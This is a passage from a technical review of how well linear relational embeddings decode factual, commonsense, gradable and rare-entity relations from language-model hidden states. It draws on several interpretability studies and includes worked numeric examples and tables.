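for related pairs and for no others. If we put L and R side by side in one matrix M, and stack e₁ and e₂ into one long vector e₁₂, this becomes Me₁₂ = 0.

Few relations would satisfy this exactly, so Nedumpozhimana and colleagues look for the best approximation. They choose M to minimize the sum of ‖Me₁₂‖² over all related pairs, while keeping ‖Me₁₂‖² at least 1 for every unrelated pair. Without this condition, M = 0 would fit any relation perfectly. The unrelated pairs are all the incorrect pairings of the relation's subjects with its objects. To make the problem easier to solve, they also restrict the directions that M can use. The error is the average of ‖Me₁₂‖² over the related pairs.

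| Class of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that one-to-one relations are more likely to be linear than one-to-many and many-to-many ones. Part–whole pairs, a many-to-many relation, have errors of 1.1 to 1.3. An error above 1 means that related pairs are, on average, further from zero than the minimum distance required of unrelated pairs. Either-or antonyms, which have fewer alternative answers, have errors of about 0.33. Individual pairs follow the same pattern. Hindi and Malayalam fit the country–language relation with India better than English does, and "banana" with "green" fits the colour relation badly.

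This result is about embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. The test starts with both words of a pair and uses no prompt or decoder head, so no model has to produce an answer. We therefore can't tell from a high error for parts and wholes whether an LRE could get from a car to one of its parts.

The test also has a consequence that has little to do with the models. Suppose a banana can be yellow or green, and the sun is yellow. Because M is linear,

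M(sun, green) = M(sun, yellow) + M(banana, green) − M(banana, yellow)

If the three pairs on the right satisfy the condition exactly, all three terms are zero, so the left side is also zero and the sun has to be green. If the sun is not green, the left side must have a length of at least 1. The lengths of the three terms on the right then add up to at least 1, and the squares of those lengths add up to at least 1/3. Some error is therefore certain, whatever the word vectors are.

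This conflict arises when subjects share some but not all of their answers. It doesn't arise in a purely one-to-many relation, such as fathers and their children, where each child has only one father. It also doesn't arise when several subjects have the same single answer.

The zero error for morphology (the inflectional and derivational classes) is also less informative than it seems. GloVe vectors have 300 entries, so a stacked pair has 600. A hundred related pairs span at most 100 of these 600 dimensions, so M can map everything in that span to zero and still give nonzero outputs for vectors outside it. If the subjects' vectors are linearly independent, which is likely for 100 words in 300 dimensions, every wrong pairing in a one-to-one relation has a component outside the span, and M can stretch this component until its length reaches 1. The study measures the error on the same pairs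 it uses to fit M, so a hundred words matched at random with a hundred others would also get an error of zero. This may be why three such different models get such similar results.

The decoder head avoids this problem with shared answers. Suppose the final states are (1, 1) for the banana and (1, 0) for the sun, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for yellow and (0, 1) for green. The banana then scores 1 for both colours, while the sun scores 1 for yellow and 0 for green. So the errors in the BATS study show that partly shared answers violate one definition of linearity, but are weak evidence that such answers stop an LRE from working.

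Two older studies of word vectors also suggest that several answers are only part of the difficulty. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, kept only the first answer for each word in BATS. They then asked whether the step from word to answer points in the same direction for every pair, more so than when they shuffle the answers. Their score is 0.5 if the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 if the two are completely separate. For word2vec, another early word-vector model, the averages were:

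- inflectional: 0.85
- derivational: 0.68
- encyclopedic: 0.56
- lexicographic: 0.54

The gap between morphological and semantic relations remains when each word has only one answer. However, keeping only one of several synonyms may itself make the steps from word to answer less regular, and the score tests translations, which add a fixed vector, rather than general linear maps.

*Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert, 2017) compares a model that treats a relation as a translation with one that uses linear regression, testing how well each picks out related pairs among unrelated ones. On a dataset with 2,825 part–whole pairs, the regression model scored 0.83 and the translation model 0.67, where 1 is perfect. On the 50 part–whole entries in BATS, the regression model scored 0.26 and the translation model 0.65. The scores don't measure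 the linear map alone, because both models also use whether the words are of the right kind. Still, parts and wholes seem to fit a linear map reasonably well if there are enough examples to learn it from.

### How a model lists several answers

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list several answers to one question. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed the cases in which all three answers were correct, which were about 70% of the countries and roughly 10 to 15% of the artists and actors. For China, both models list Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

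A model could produce such a list in at least two ways. It could raise the score of a different city at each step, or raise the scores of all the cities at every step and then lower the scores of those already listed. To find out which, Yan and Jia applied the decoder head to what attention and the MLPs add to the last token's state at each layer. This shows which tokens each addition makes more or less likely.

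The results fit the second description. In the middle layers, attention mainly copies information about the subject to the last token. From those layers on, the MLPs raise the scores of all three answers at every step, including answers already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the scores of the answers already given, and the MLPs strengthen this effect.

Earlier answers also help the model find new ones. When Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to an earlier answer, the MLPs promoted the remaining answers less. They also added noise to the earlier answers, then restored the clean outputs of selected components. The most effective restoration raised the probability of the model's next answer by about 0.55, and the increase was similar when they added noise to the subject instead.

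Yan and Jia used only one prompt per model and dataset, and applying the decoder head to early layers can be unreliable. They did not fit any linear maps, but the mechanism they describe suggests which parts a linear map could capture.

Several answers per subject should be easy for a linear map to handle. The model raises the scores of several objects within one final state, and an LRE's single output vector can do the same. For example, an LRE could map China's subject state to a final state that gives Beijing a score of 5, Shanghai 4 and Guangzhou 3.

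For the second answer, Shanghai has to come out on top. But China's subject state has not changed, because information only flows forward and the list comes after the word "China". A map that sees only this state will put Beijing first every time. To do better, it needs a second input, a state a that represents the answers already given:

o = Ws + Va + b

Here V is a second matrix, which lowers the scores of the answers in a. Suppose it takes 4 points off each of them:

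| City | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Guangzhou | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The highest-scoring city now changes from Beijing to Shanghai to Guangzhou. Subtracting points is linear, so two matrices and a constant could in principle perform the suppression. Choosing the highest-scoring city is not linear, but this happens outside the map, when the model outputs the city.

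The mechanism may not divide neatly into Ws and Va. Yan and Jia found that the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) that most often raise relevant tokens also tend to lower them most often. The standard LRE tests require only one answer about each subject, so a failure to suppress earlier answers can't explain the low scores for fathers or chief executives.

### Large answer ranges

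Hernandez and colleagues suspected large answer ranges. If we group their 46 scores on GPT-J by range, the largest ranges do have by far the lowest faithfulness:

| Answer range | Relations | Mean faithfulness | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.56 and 0.98 |
| 11 to 40 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.31 and 0.92 |
| 41 to 100 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.15 and 0.98 |
| Over 100 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 and 0.21 |

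The last row consists of fathers (968 objects), mothers (962), chief executives (287) and company headquarters (163). With only four relations, two of them about parents, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of possible objects from whatever else these relations share.

The ten relations with 41 to 100 objects are more informative. Four are linguistic and average 0.89: past tenses (76 objects, 0.95), superlatives (79, 0.93), comparatives (57, 0.98) and antonyms (95, 0.69). The other six, which include archnemeses, tools and Pokémon evolutions, average 0.36. The two groups have similar ranges of object counts, so something else must explain the gap in scores.

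Relations with more possible answers should be harder to decode, but the number of answers does not explain why some relations score so much lower than others. Suppose each wrong answer has a 0.5% chance of scoring above the right one, independently of the others. The right answer then scores highest 98% of the time with 5 possible answers, 24% with 287, and less than 1% with 968. On the same assumption, past tenses should score about 0.69, and Pokémon evolutions, with 44 possible answers, about 0.81. Their actual scores are 0.95 and 0.15, so the chance of confusing the right answer with any one wrong answer must vary a great deal between relations.

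A matrix is large enough to hold this many answers. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a matrix can map up to 4,096 linearly independent subject states to any chosen final states, which would be enough for every father in the dataset. However, such a matrix might only memorise the list, and using eight Jacobians is not guaranteed to find it.

The answer range also depends on how many facts the dataset contains. The capital relation has 24 objects because Hernandez and colleagues included 24 countries, while the father relation has 968 because they included 991 people. If they had tested the father relation on only 24 people, its range would have been about 24. But at the same layer and with the same eight examples, the LRE would have made the same predictions for those people, because it always predicts from GPT-J's whole vocabulary, however many objects the dataset lists.

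So if a large range of answers causes failures, it has to be the range that the model treats as possible. We don't know how large that range is for any of the relations, but it's unlikely to be small for past tenses. English has thousands of verbs, and the dataset includes only 76 of them.

The mean number of subjects per object, k, has the same weakness as a measure and is a poor predictor of faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.355 between k and faithfulness across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time. They also found that k affects how well one can predict faithfulness from the subject alone. Easy guessing, as with the landmarks in Antarctica, may explain some of the correlation.

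The 28 relations also leave out the linguistic ones, which include some of the clearest counterexamples. On GPT-J, capitals, largest cities, past tenses and superlatives score between 0.88 and 0.95, while fathers, mothers and chief executives score between 0.06 and 0.14, although all seven relations have a k between 1.00 and 1.04.

Linear maps probably work for past tenses and superlatives because the answers follow a rule. Much the same change turns "walk" into "walked" and "jump" into "jumped", so a map estimated from eight verbs can work for a ninth. No rule gives the name of a person's father, but the relation between countries and their capitals has no rule either, and it scores 0.88.

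## Do commonsense relations and gradable attributes resist linear decoding?

Neither commonsense relations nor gradable attributes resist linear decoding as a whole, though both seem likely to give a linear map trouble. Writers rarely state commonsense facts such as that ice is solid, and some of these facts, such as where a teacher works, hold only loosely. Gradable attributes come in degrees, so there is no natural point at which a small animal becomes a medium-sized one.

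### Eight commonsense relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested eight commonsense relations on GPT-J. The second column below gives the average number of facts left to test after the usual filtering.

| Relation | Facts tested | Answer range | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance → phase of matter | 30 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Object → superclass | 53 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
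| Fruit → outside colour | 12 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fruit → inside colour | 10 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Word → sentiment | 47 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Occupation → workplace | 18 | 24 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Task → type of person | 18 | 32 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Task → tool | 31 | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

Faithfulness varies almost as much among commonsense relations as among factual ones, so knowing that a relation is commonsense doesn't help much in predicting how well an LRE will decode it.

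Some of these tests are too small to rank relations with similar scores. One fruit changes a colour score by eight to ten percentage points. If we treat the fruits as a random sample, the standard error is about 0.12 for outside colours and 0.15 for inside colours, so the gap between the two could easily be chance. The same is true of the gap between workplaces and types of person. Averaging over 24 trials doesn't solve this, because every trial draws on the same few dozen fruits or tasks. But the gap between phases of matter and tools is nearly six times its standard error. Of the high scores, the one for outside colour is the least certain, because Christ and colleagues got a much lower score for it.

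The three relations with more than 20 answers have the three lowest scores. The constant b may help explain this. Eight example substances can cover all three phases of matter, so b can already favour the right words. The tool relation has 51 tools for 52 tasks, so the right tool is almost never among the examples, and b may favour the wrong tools. This can't be the full explanation, because capitals also differ from one country to the next and the LRE still decodes them well.

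The eight relations look better on causality, which a helpful constant doesn't affect because the edit uses only W and has to produce a different object each time. All eight score at least 0.76, so even the tool relation fails much less badly than the father and chief executive relations.

There is less evidence from newer models. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations because it is easier to count how often those facts occur in training text. Rohweder and colleagues compared their LREs with a readout that uses the prompt "is known for", which makes sense after the name of a person or country but not after a task.

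### Word forms and word meanings

Xia and Kalita tested LREs on a wider range of word relations. They turned the word pairs of BATS into prompts for GPT-J and Llama-7B, such as "To fulfill results in a", which should be completed with "fulfillment". The models completed nearly all the pairs correctly. Xia and Kalita estimated each LRE in the original way. For GPT-J, they read the subject state at layers 3 to 9, kept the best layer, and averaged four runs. They used a β of 7, about three times the value Hernandez and colleagues use for GPT-J.

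They also tried Ws by itself, without b or β. The faithfulness scores on GPT-J are:

| Map | 14 morphological relations | Non-morphological relations |
|---|---|---|
| βWs + b | 95% | 61% |
| Ws | 90% | 40% |

For morphology, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the linear map's success. It turns "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women", so it does more than add an "s". Some of the successes are less impressive, though, because the top token is only the stem of the correct word. Xia and Kalita found that for adjectives that take "-ness", the top token was the full noun in 7 cases and only the stem in 35. For plurals, it was the full form in all 42 cases.

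For the other relations, the constant b matters much more. In *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) compared plurals with the colours of things in several languages on Llama-7B. For plurals, the matrix alone (Ws) scored 56% and the full LRE (Ws + b) scored 68%. For colours, the scores were 19% and 70%, and adding b to the subject state without the matrix scored 45%. Xia and Kalita suggest that the matrix produces alternate forms of a word, while the constant handles "conceptual shifts".

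This seems plausible. The state for "child" probably already favours words close to "children", whereas the state for "banana" favours fruit and food, so something has to move the output towards colours. But adding a constant can also raise the score by making the most common colour in the list more likely. The 45% for s + b could come from either effect.

The 61% average covers both encyclopedic relations, such as capitals, and lexical relations, such as synonyms, hypernyms (the category a thing belongs to) and parts of wholes. It therefore doesn't measure how well an LRE decodes lexical relations alone. The superclass relation of Hernandez and colleagues is in effect a hypernym relation, and its score of 0.85 suggests that an LRE can decode hypernyms, at least with only ten categories to choose from.

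Xia and Kalita suggest that linear maps work less well for a relation when many of its answers start with the same token. They count 35 different first tokens among the answers for synonyms that differ in intensity, and only 4 for adjectives that take "over-". But fewer possible first tokens should, if anything, make a match easier.

BATS could also have provided a direct test of gradedness, because it separates gradable antonyms, such as hot and cold, which allow states in between, from binary ones, such as dead and alive. But Xia and Kalita left out the gradable antonyms and the comparatives because of problems preparing the data, so their antonym scores cover only the binary kind.

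### Bigger, biggest, positive, old

The output of a relation about a gradable attribute can be another form of a word ("bigger" for "big"), a coarse label (whether a word is positive), or a magnitude (the year someone was born).

Linear maps decode word forms well, and comparatives and superlatives are among the best-scoring relations on GPT-J. But a model can turn "big" into "bigger" without representing how big anything is, so these scores are better evidence about morphology than about degree. Christ and colleagues found that the map for a word's first letter also works well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

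Antonyms depend more on meaning and score lower. This might be because the adjectives are gradable, but it might also be because an adjective such as "big" has several almost equally good opposites, including "small" and "little".

The evidence on coarse labels is mixed. Hernandez and colleagues report scores of 0.63 for a word's sentiment, which has three possible answers, and 0.68 for whether people in an occupation are typically young or old. With two labels, always choosing the more common one would be right at least half the time. The occupation score also barely changes with the choice of examples (standard deviation 0.03), as one would expect if the map gave nearly every occupation the same label. But all the edits successfully switch young and old, so W contains a direction that separates them.

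### Ordered categories from a single magnitude

Degrees do not in themselves prevent a linear map from choosing the right label. Suppose one coordinate of the subject state is a magnitude x, such as an animal's size on some scale, and the tokens get these scores:

- small: 0
- medium: x − 1
- large: 2x − 3

Each score is a straight line in x, but the winner changes as x grows:

| x | small | medium | large | Top token |
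|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | small |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | medium |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | large |

"Medium" overtakes "small" at x = 1, and "large" overtakes "medium" at x = 2. An LRE can produce these scores by copying x into the final state and adding b = (0, 1), which gives (x, 1). The output vectors are (0, 0) for "small", (1, −1) for "medium" and (2, −3) for "large".

The same construction works for any number of ordered categories. Number them from 0, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the boundaries between them. Category k gets the score

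kx − (t₁ + … + tₖ)

This score differs from that of the category below by x − tₖ, so their order reverses exactly at the boundary, x = tₖ. A real model's output vectors are fixed, but if the labels' output vectors are linearly independent, some choice of W and b still produces the required scores.

The example also shows why the constant b matters. Without it, the final state is (x, 0), the scores are 0, x and 2x, and every animal with a positive x is classified as large. An error in β can also cause misclassification. If it doubles W while b stays the same, the boundaries move from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1, so an animal with x = 1.5 is wrongly classified as large.

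Hernandez and colleagues use β = 2.25 for every relation on GPT-J, but in four relations where they measured how much the Jacobian underestimates the change, the average factor ranged from 2.5 to 4.3. An LRE could therefore have the right direction for sentiment but put the boundary between neutral and positive in the wrong place, which might explain part of the modest score for sentiment. They didn't measure the factor for sentiment, so this is only a guess.

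A linear map fails when the same label applies at both ends of a scale. For example, a body temperature is dangerous if it is too low or too high, and safe in between. The difference between the scores for "dangerous" and "safe" is a linear function of temperature, which crosses zero only once, so the label can change only once. The map would need another coordinate, such as the distance from normal temperature. Labels like small, medium and large don't have this problem.

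### Years, populations and other magnitudes

No published study seems to fit an LRE to graded magnitudes such as size or price. Hernandez and colleagues list numerical and physical relations among those they did not explore. Their closest tests used a president's year of birth (0.54) and year of election (0.52), each with about ten presidents. The way models split years into tokens complicates the scoring.

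Better evidence comes from trained linear maps that output a number instead of a token. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B for birth years, death years, populations, elevations, longitudes and latitudes, with 1,000 well-known entities for each property. They used partial least squares, a form of linear regression based on a few predictive directions, to predict the model's answer from the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name. R², the share of the variation that the regression explains, was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. For birth years, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional hidden state gave an R² of 0.91.

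A map can predict birth years with an R² of 0.91 and still have low faithfulness, because the standard deviation of its errors is √(1 − 0.91) = 0.3 times that of the birth years. If the birth years had a standard deviation of 100 years, the predictions would typically be off by about 30 years. They would fall in roughly the right period but hardly ever match the exact year.

Heinzerling and Inui also tested whether the model uses these directions. When they moved the hidden state for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, along one of them, the model's answer for his birth year changed to 1929, then 1932, then 1941. Moving it the other way gave years in the 1880s, but also 1619. For the German town of Zittau, the model's population answer rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The edits mostly change the answer in the right direction, but equal steps do not produce equal changes.

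Whether a linear map can decode a magnitude also depends on the scale. If a hidden state contains the logarithm of a number as a coordinate, a linear map can read the logarithm but not the number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) therefore fits its regressions to base-2 logarithms. The scale makes no difference for ordered categories, because a boundary at 1,000 becomes a boundary at 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

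Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, used linear regressions to predict the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. The regressions overfitted considerably, with an R² of over 0.93 on the training examples and 0.54 to 0.69 on new ones. The average hidden states for ones, tens, hundreds and so on did not lie in order along a line, but a linear map can recover an order without this. For example, the points (1, 5), (2, −3) and (3, 4) zigzag across the plane, but their first coordinates are still in order.

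Words for size may have a simpler arrangement. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic" lie roughly in order along one direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Digits and months each have their own direction, almost at right angles to the one for size. The evidence is thin because each scale has at most about a dozen items. The correlation for months is 0.41, which would arise by chance about one time in five with twelve items. Christ and colleagues likewise found no shared map for six age-related relations, but those relations have answers as different as "lamb", "young" and a year of birth.

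Linear maps can also give exact numbers in arithmetic. Christ and colleagues trained maps on GPT-J for 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13". The maps were right about 99% of the time for relations in the training set and 96% of the time for relations left out of it, where the system had to construct the matrix from a representation of the relation. Unlike the population of Zittau, however, these answers follow from a rule.

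These regressions don't show how a model came to represent a magnitude. Word vectors built only from which words occur together may contain some of the same information, so *World Properties without World Models* (2026) proposes them as a baseline.

### Large mice and small elephants

Whether we call an animal large depends on both its size and what we compare it with, which linguists call the comparison class. For example, a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant.

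Let x be the animal's size, m the typical size for its class, and d how far from typical an animal must be to count as small or large. These scores give the right label:

- small: m − x
- medium: d
- large: x − m

The answer is "large" when x is more than d above m, and "small" when x is more than d below it. For example, x and m could be base-10 logarithms of weight in grams, with d = 0.1 for both species. A typical mouse weighs 20 grams (m = 1.30) and a typical elephant weighs four tonnes (m = 6.60).

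| Animal | x | small | medium | large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse of 30 grams | 1.48 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Elephant of 2.5 tonnes | 6.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The same linear map scores the mouse as large and the elephant as small. The subject state has to contain m and d, which come from the comparison class, but the map can still be linear. A precise rating such as (x − m)/d is not linear in these values, because it divides by d.

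The prompt may also name the class after the subject, as in "Compared with other pets, it is". Then the subject state can't contain m for pets, because information only flows forward. An LRE could still work with a separate constant for each class, since m is only added or subtracted.

Decoding a weight from "a large mouse" is harder. The answer is above the species' typical weight for "large" and below it for "small", by an amount that depends on the species. The map would have to multiply a value from the adjective by a value from the noun, which a linear map can't do. However, the model's early layers could do the multiplication before the LRE reads the subject state at "mouse".

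Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, provide the closest evidence that models represent size relative to a class. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of things and used the resulting vectors to predict human ratings on 52 combinations of category and feature, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 combinations had correlations above 0.5. The weakest was for the age of clothing. But people rated each thing relative to its category, so the ratings capture that a mouse is small for an animal and don't test whether a particular mouse is large for a mouse.

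Stating the scale in the prompt can also help. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) used trained linear maps to read ordered labels, such as a person's age group, from models that take images as well as text. On one dataset, a prompt that specified the scale raised the rank correlation from at most 0.37 to about 0.76. These maps read the last token's state, which can contain information from both the image and the scale, so the result doesn't show that a subject state contains the comparison class. One could test that by estimating an LRE from mice that are large or small for their species and checking whether it correctly labels elephants as large or small for theirs.

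## Do linear maps fail on facts about rare entities?

Linear maps tend to fail on relations whose subjects and objects seldom appear together in the training text. A country and its capital often appear together, while a musician and their father may do so in only a few documents. The subject's own rarity matters less, since a famous person can have an obscure father. It is unclear whether infrequent co-occurrence causes the failures, because no published experiment seems to have varied how often a fact appears in the training text and then tested how well a linear map decodes it.

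### Counting subjects and objects in the training text

Merullo and colleagues looked for a link between LREs and training text in 25 of the factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. These relations contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. (The continents of landmarks drop out of the analysis, which leaves 24 relations.)

They searched for all these names in the roughly two trillion tokens of Dolma, the training text of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. OLMo is trained on batches of fixed-length sequences, and they counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. Such a sequence might not state the fact, but earlier research had found co-occurrence to be a good proxy for this. Counting by batch also shows how many co-occurrences a model has been trained on at any point, so they could compare the counts with LREs from eight checkpoints, copies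 of a model saved at different stages of training. They didn't have counts by batch for GPT-J, so they counted co-occurrences by document in its training corpus, the Pile.

Across relations, an LRE's causality score has a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average number of times the subject and object occur together. The correlation is 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 100 co-occurrences counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

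Above a certain average count, causality scores are nearly perfect, with a mean above 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract swaps the rounded figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B. OLMo-1B needs more than twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, so larger models may need fewer examples. But GPT-J has the lowest threshold, even though it is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B. This could be because it was trained on a different corpus, or because its counts come from whole documents.

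These thresholds are averages over a relation, so we can't infer from them how often a model has to see a single fact. Suppose a relation has ten facts, nine with 20 co-occurrences and one with 20,000. The average is 2,018, which is above the threshold for OLMo-7B, even though nine of the ten facts are rare. The geometric mean would be about 40. Some relations below the thresholds also have good LREs.

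The thresholds seem to hold throughout training. After 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, relations with enough co-occurrences already tend to have high causality scores. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the number of co-occurrences matters, rather than how far training has progressed. This makes it less likely that LREs simply improve as the model gets better at everything. However, the relations that pass the threshold early are common throughout the corpus, such as the languages and capitals of countries. If some other property makes these relations easy to decode, it would do so at every checkpoint.

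Merullo and colleagues also used the link in reverse, estimating how often a name occurs in training text from how well an LRE works. Their regression gave approximate frequencies for relations it wasn't fitted on, and even for a different model trained on different text. It did much better than a regression that used only the model's accuracy and answer probabilities, so the quality of an LRE contains information about frequency that accuracy doesn't.

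The link is weaker for the eight commonsense relations, at 0.42. Co-occurrence is a poorer proxy for these relations because a writer can explain what historians do without using the dataset's phrase "researching history".

### Facts the model knows but the map misses

LREs fail on some rare facts that the model knows. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the LRE's causality score is only 44%. A star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times on average. On GPT-J, the LRE misses 59% of the stars that the model gets right. A model may also not have learned many rare facts, in which case no linear map could decode them.

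The stars may be a less clear case of rarity than they seem, though. One star in the dataset is named "rho01 Cnc", but astronomers usually call it 55 Cancri, so a search for the exact name will miss most texts about it. "Cnc" is also the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model could work out the answer from the name without reading anything about the star. If many of the stars have names like this, the 84% partly measures whether the model knows the abbreviations. The LRE would still fail to reproduce something the model can do, but rarity might not be the reason.

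Models can also store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They count it as recalled if the model can answer four questions without the passage, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. For Gemini-3-Pro without step-by-step thinking, the results were:

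| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

So this model has stored nearly all of the rarer facts but often can't recall them. Smaller models lack many more facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma3 lacked 85% of the facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Most models in LRE studies have one to thirteen billion parameters, so they probably lack many of the rare facts too.

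Hernandez and colleagues test only facts that the model recalls correctly, so neither missing knowledge nor failed recall can explain the low scores for fathers and chief executives on GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues don't filter facts this way, so on OLMo-3-7B the LRE may have to reproduce a name that the model only guessed.

Co-occurrence also predicts whether a model knows a fact at all. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the people, places and other entities in each passage. For their one-billion-parameter model, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the number of passages that mention either one. Linear relations might therefore just be the relations that a model knows well.

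Mehri and Schütze (2026) found in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that the two differ. For 70 relations, such as the one from places to continents, they replaced each answer with a random word, usually an animal. If "crab" replaces Europe, for example, the new answer for Paris is "crab". They trained 11 models on some of these new facts without mentioning continents, then asked about places left out of training, such as Munich. A model can only get "crab" for Munich by using what it had already learned about where Munich is.

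The models did this much better for some relations than for others. Before the extra training, Mehri and Schütze had measured how well a trained linear classifier could read the original answers from the subject states. The classifier's accuracy predicted success on the new facts, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the model. The model's recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the classifier's accuracy. So a model can recall two relations equally well but represent one of them more linearly and more usefully.

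Controlling for how often the subjects appear in Dolma barely changed the main correlation, which stayed between 0.85 and 0.91. Famous subjects alone therefore don't explain the usefulness of linear relations. But each answer had to have at least five subjects, which rules out relations like father and chief executive, where almost every subject has a different answer.

### Object frequency on OLMo-3-7B

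Rohweder and colleagues obtained a different ranking of frequencies when they compared the faithfulness of 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B with document counts from its training text:

| Frequency measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the object | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Documents with both | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Here the object's frequency predicts the score best, and the subject's frequency barely predicts it. But with only 28 relations, the 95% interval around the 0.46 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the difference between object frequency and joint frequency could be due to chance.

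The relations that succeed are consistent with a link to object frequency. Countries, sports and languages are common in text, and LREs often decode them well, whereas the names of people's parents are mostly rare. Having a common first token doesn't seem to help, as when an obscure father is called John. Faithfulness has a correlation of only −0.11 with the probability that the model gives the answer's first token after generic text.

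It also seems to matter whether the object appears in text independently of the subject. Let P(s | o) be the share of documents about the object that also mention the subject. This is close to 1 for a father whom people mention only because of his famous child, and close to 0 for a country with thousands of landmarks. Its correlation with faithfulness is −0.41. The reverse share, P(o | s), correlates at 0.45. These two results aren't independent of the table above, because

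P(o | s) / P(s | o) = (documents with o) / (documents with s)

so both shares partly reflect how common the object is compared with the subject.

There are several possible reasons why this study and the earlier one disagree about object frequency:

- **The score.** Rohweder and colleagues use faithfulness, which common answers can inflate, instead of causality. In the data for Merullo and colleagues' regression, the two scores correlate at only 0.45 on OLMo-7B and 0.36 on GPT-J.
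- **The relations.** The OLMo-3 study adds people's native languages and the religion, birthplace and gender that go with a first name. Three of these four relations have faithfulness above 0.9, and their answers are common words, which probably strengthens the correlation with object frequency.
- **The model.** OLMo-3-7B is newer. If its training text takes most relations past the point where more co-occurrences help, the remaining differences in joint frequency would matter less. No one seems to have checked this.

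The counting method probably matters less. Rohweder and colleagues count a pair if both names appear anywhere in the same document, but Merullo and colleagues found that document counts and sequence counts correlate at 0.99 for OLMo.

Both studies share a weakness. They search for names as strings of text, so a search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the football team and the animal. Searching for other names for the same entity as well can add more irrelevant results. When Gottesman and colleagues did this for their sample of Wikipedia entities, ignoring capital letters, the share of relevant passages fell to as low as 27%, compared with at least 97% for their own labels. This may distort the counts for people and companies more than those for countries, whose names are less ambiguous.

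To find out which difference matters, one could calculate both scores for the same relations on one model and compare each with the same counts.

### Obscure people with famous names

A rare name can also cause trouble because it resembles a better-known one. Rohweder and colleagues used their "is known for" readout to see which words the subject state favours for individual people and stars:

- For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token is "whistlebl". A law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.
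- For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.
- For the star rho01 Cnc, they include "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition. In these examples the last part of the name seems to dominate. The model can use the first name to tell the two Sobels apart, since information flows from "Barry" to "Sobel". But if a model was trained on little text about Barry Sobel, its subject state may mostly describe the rabbi.

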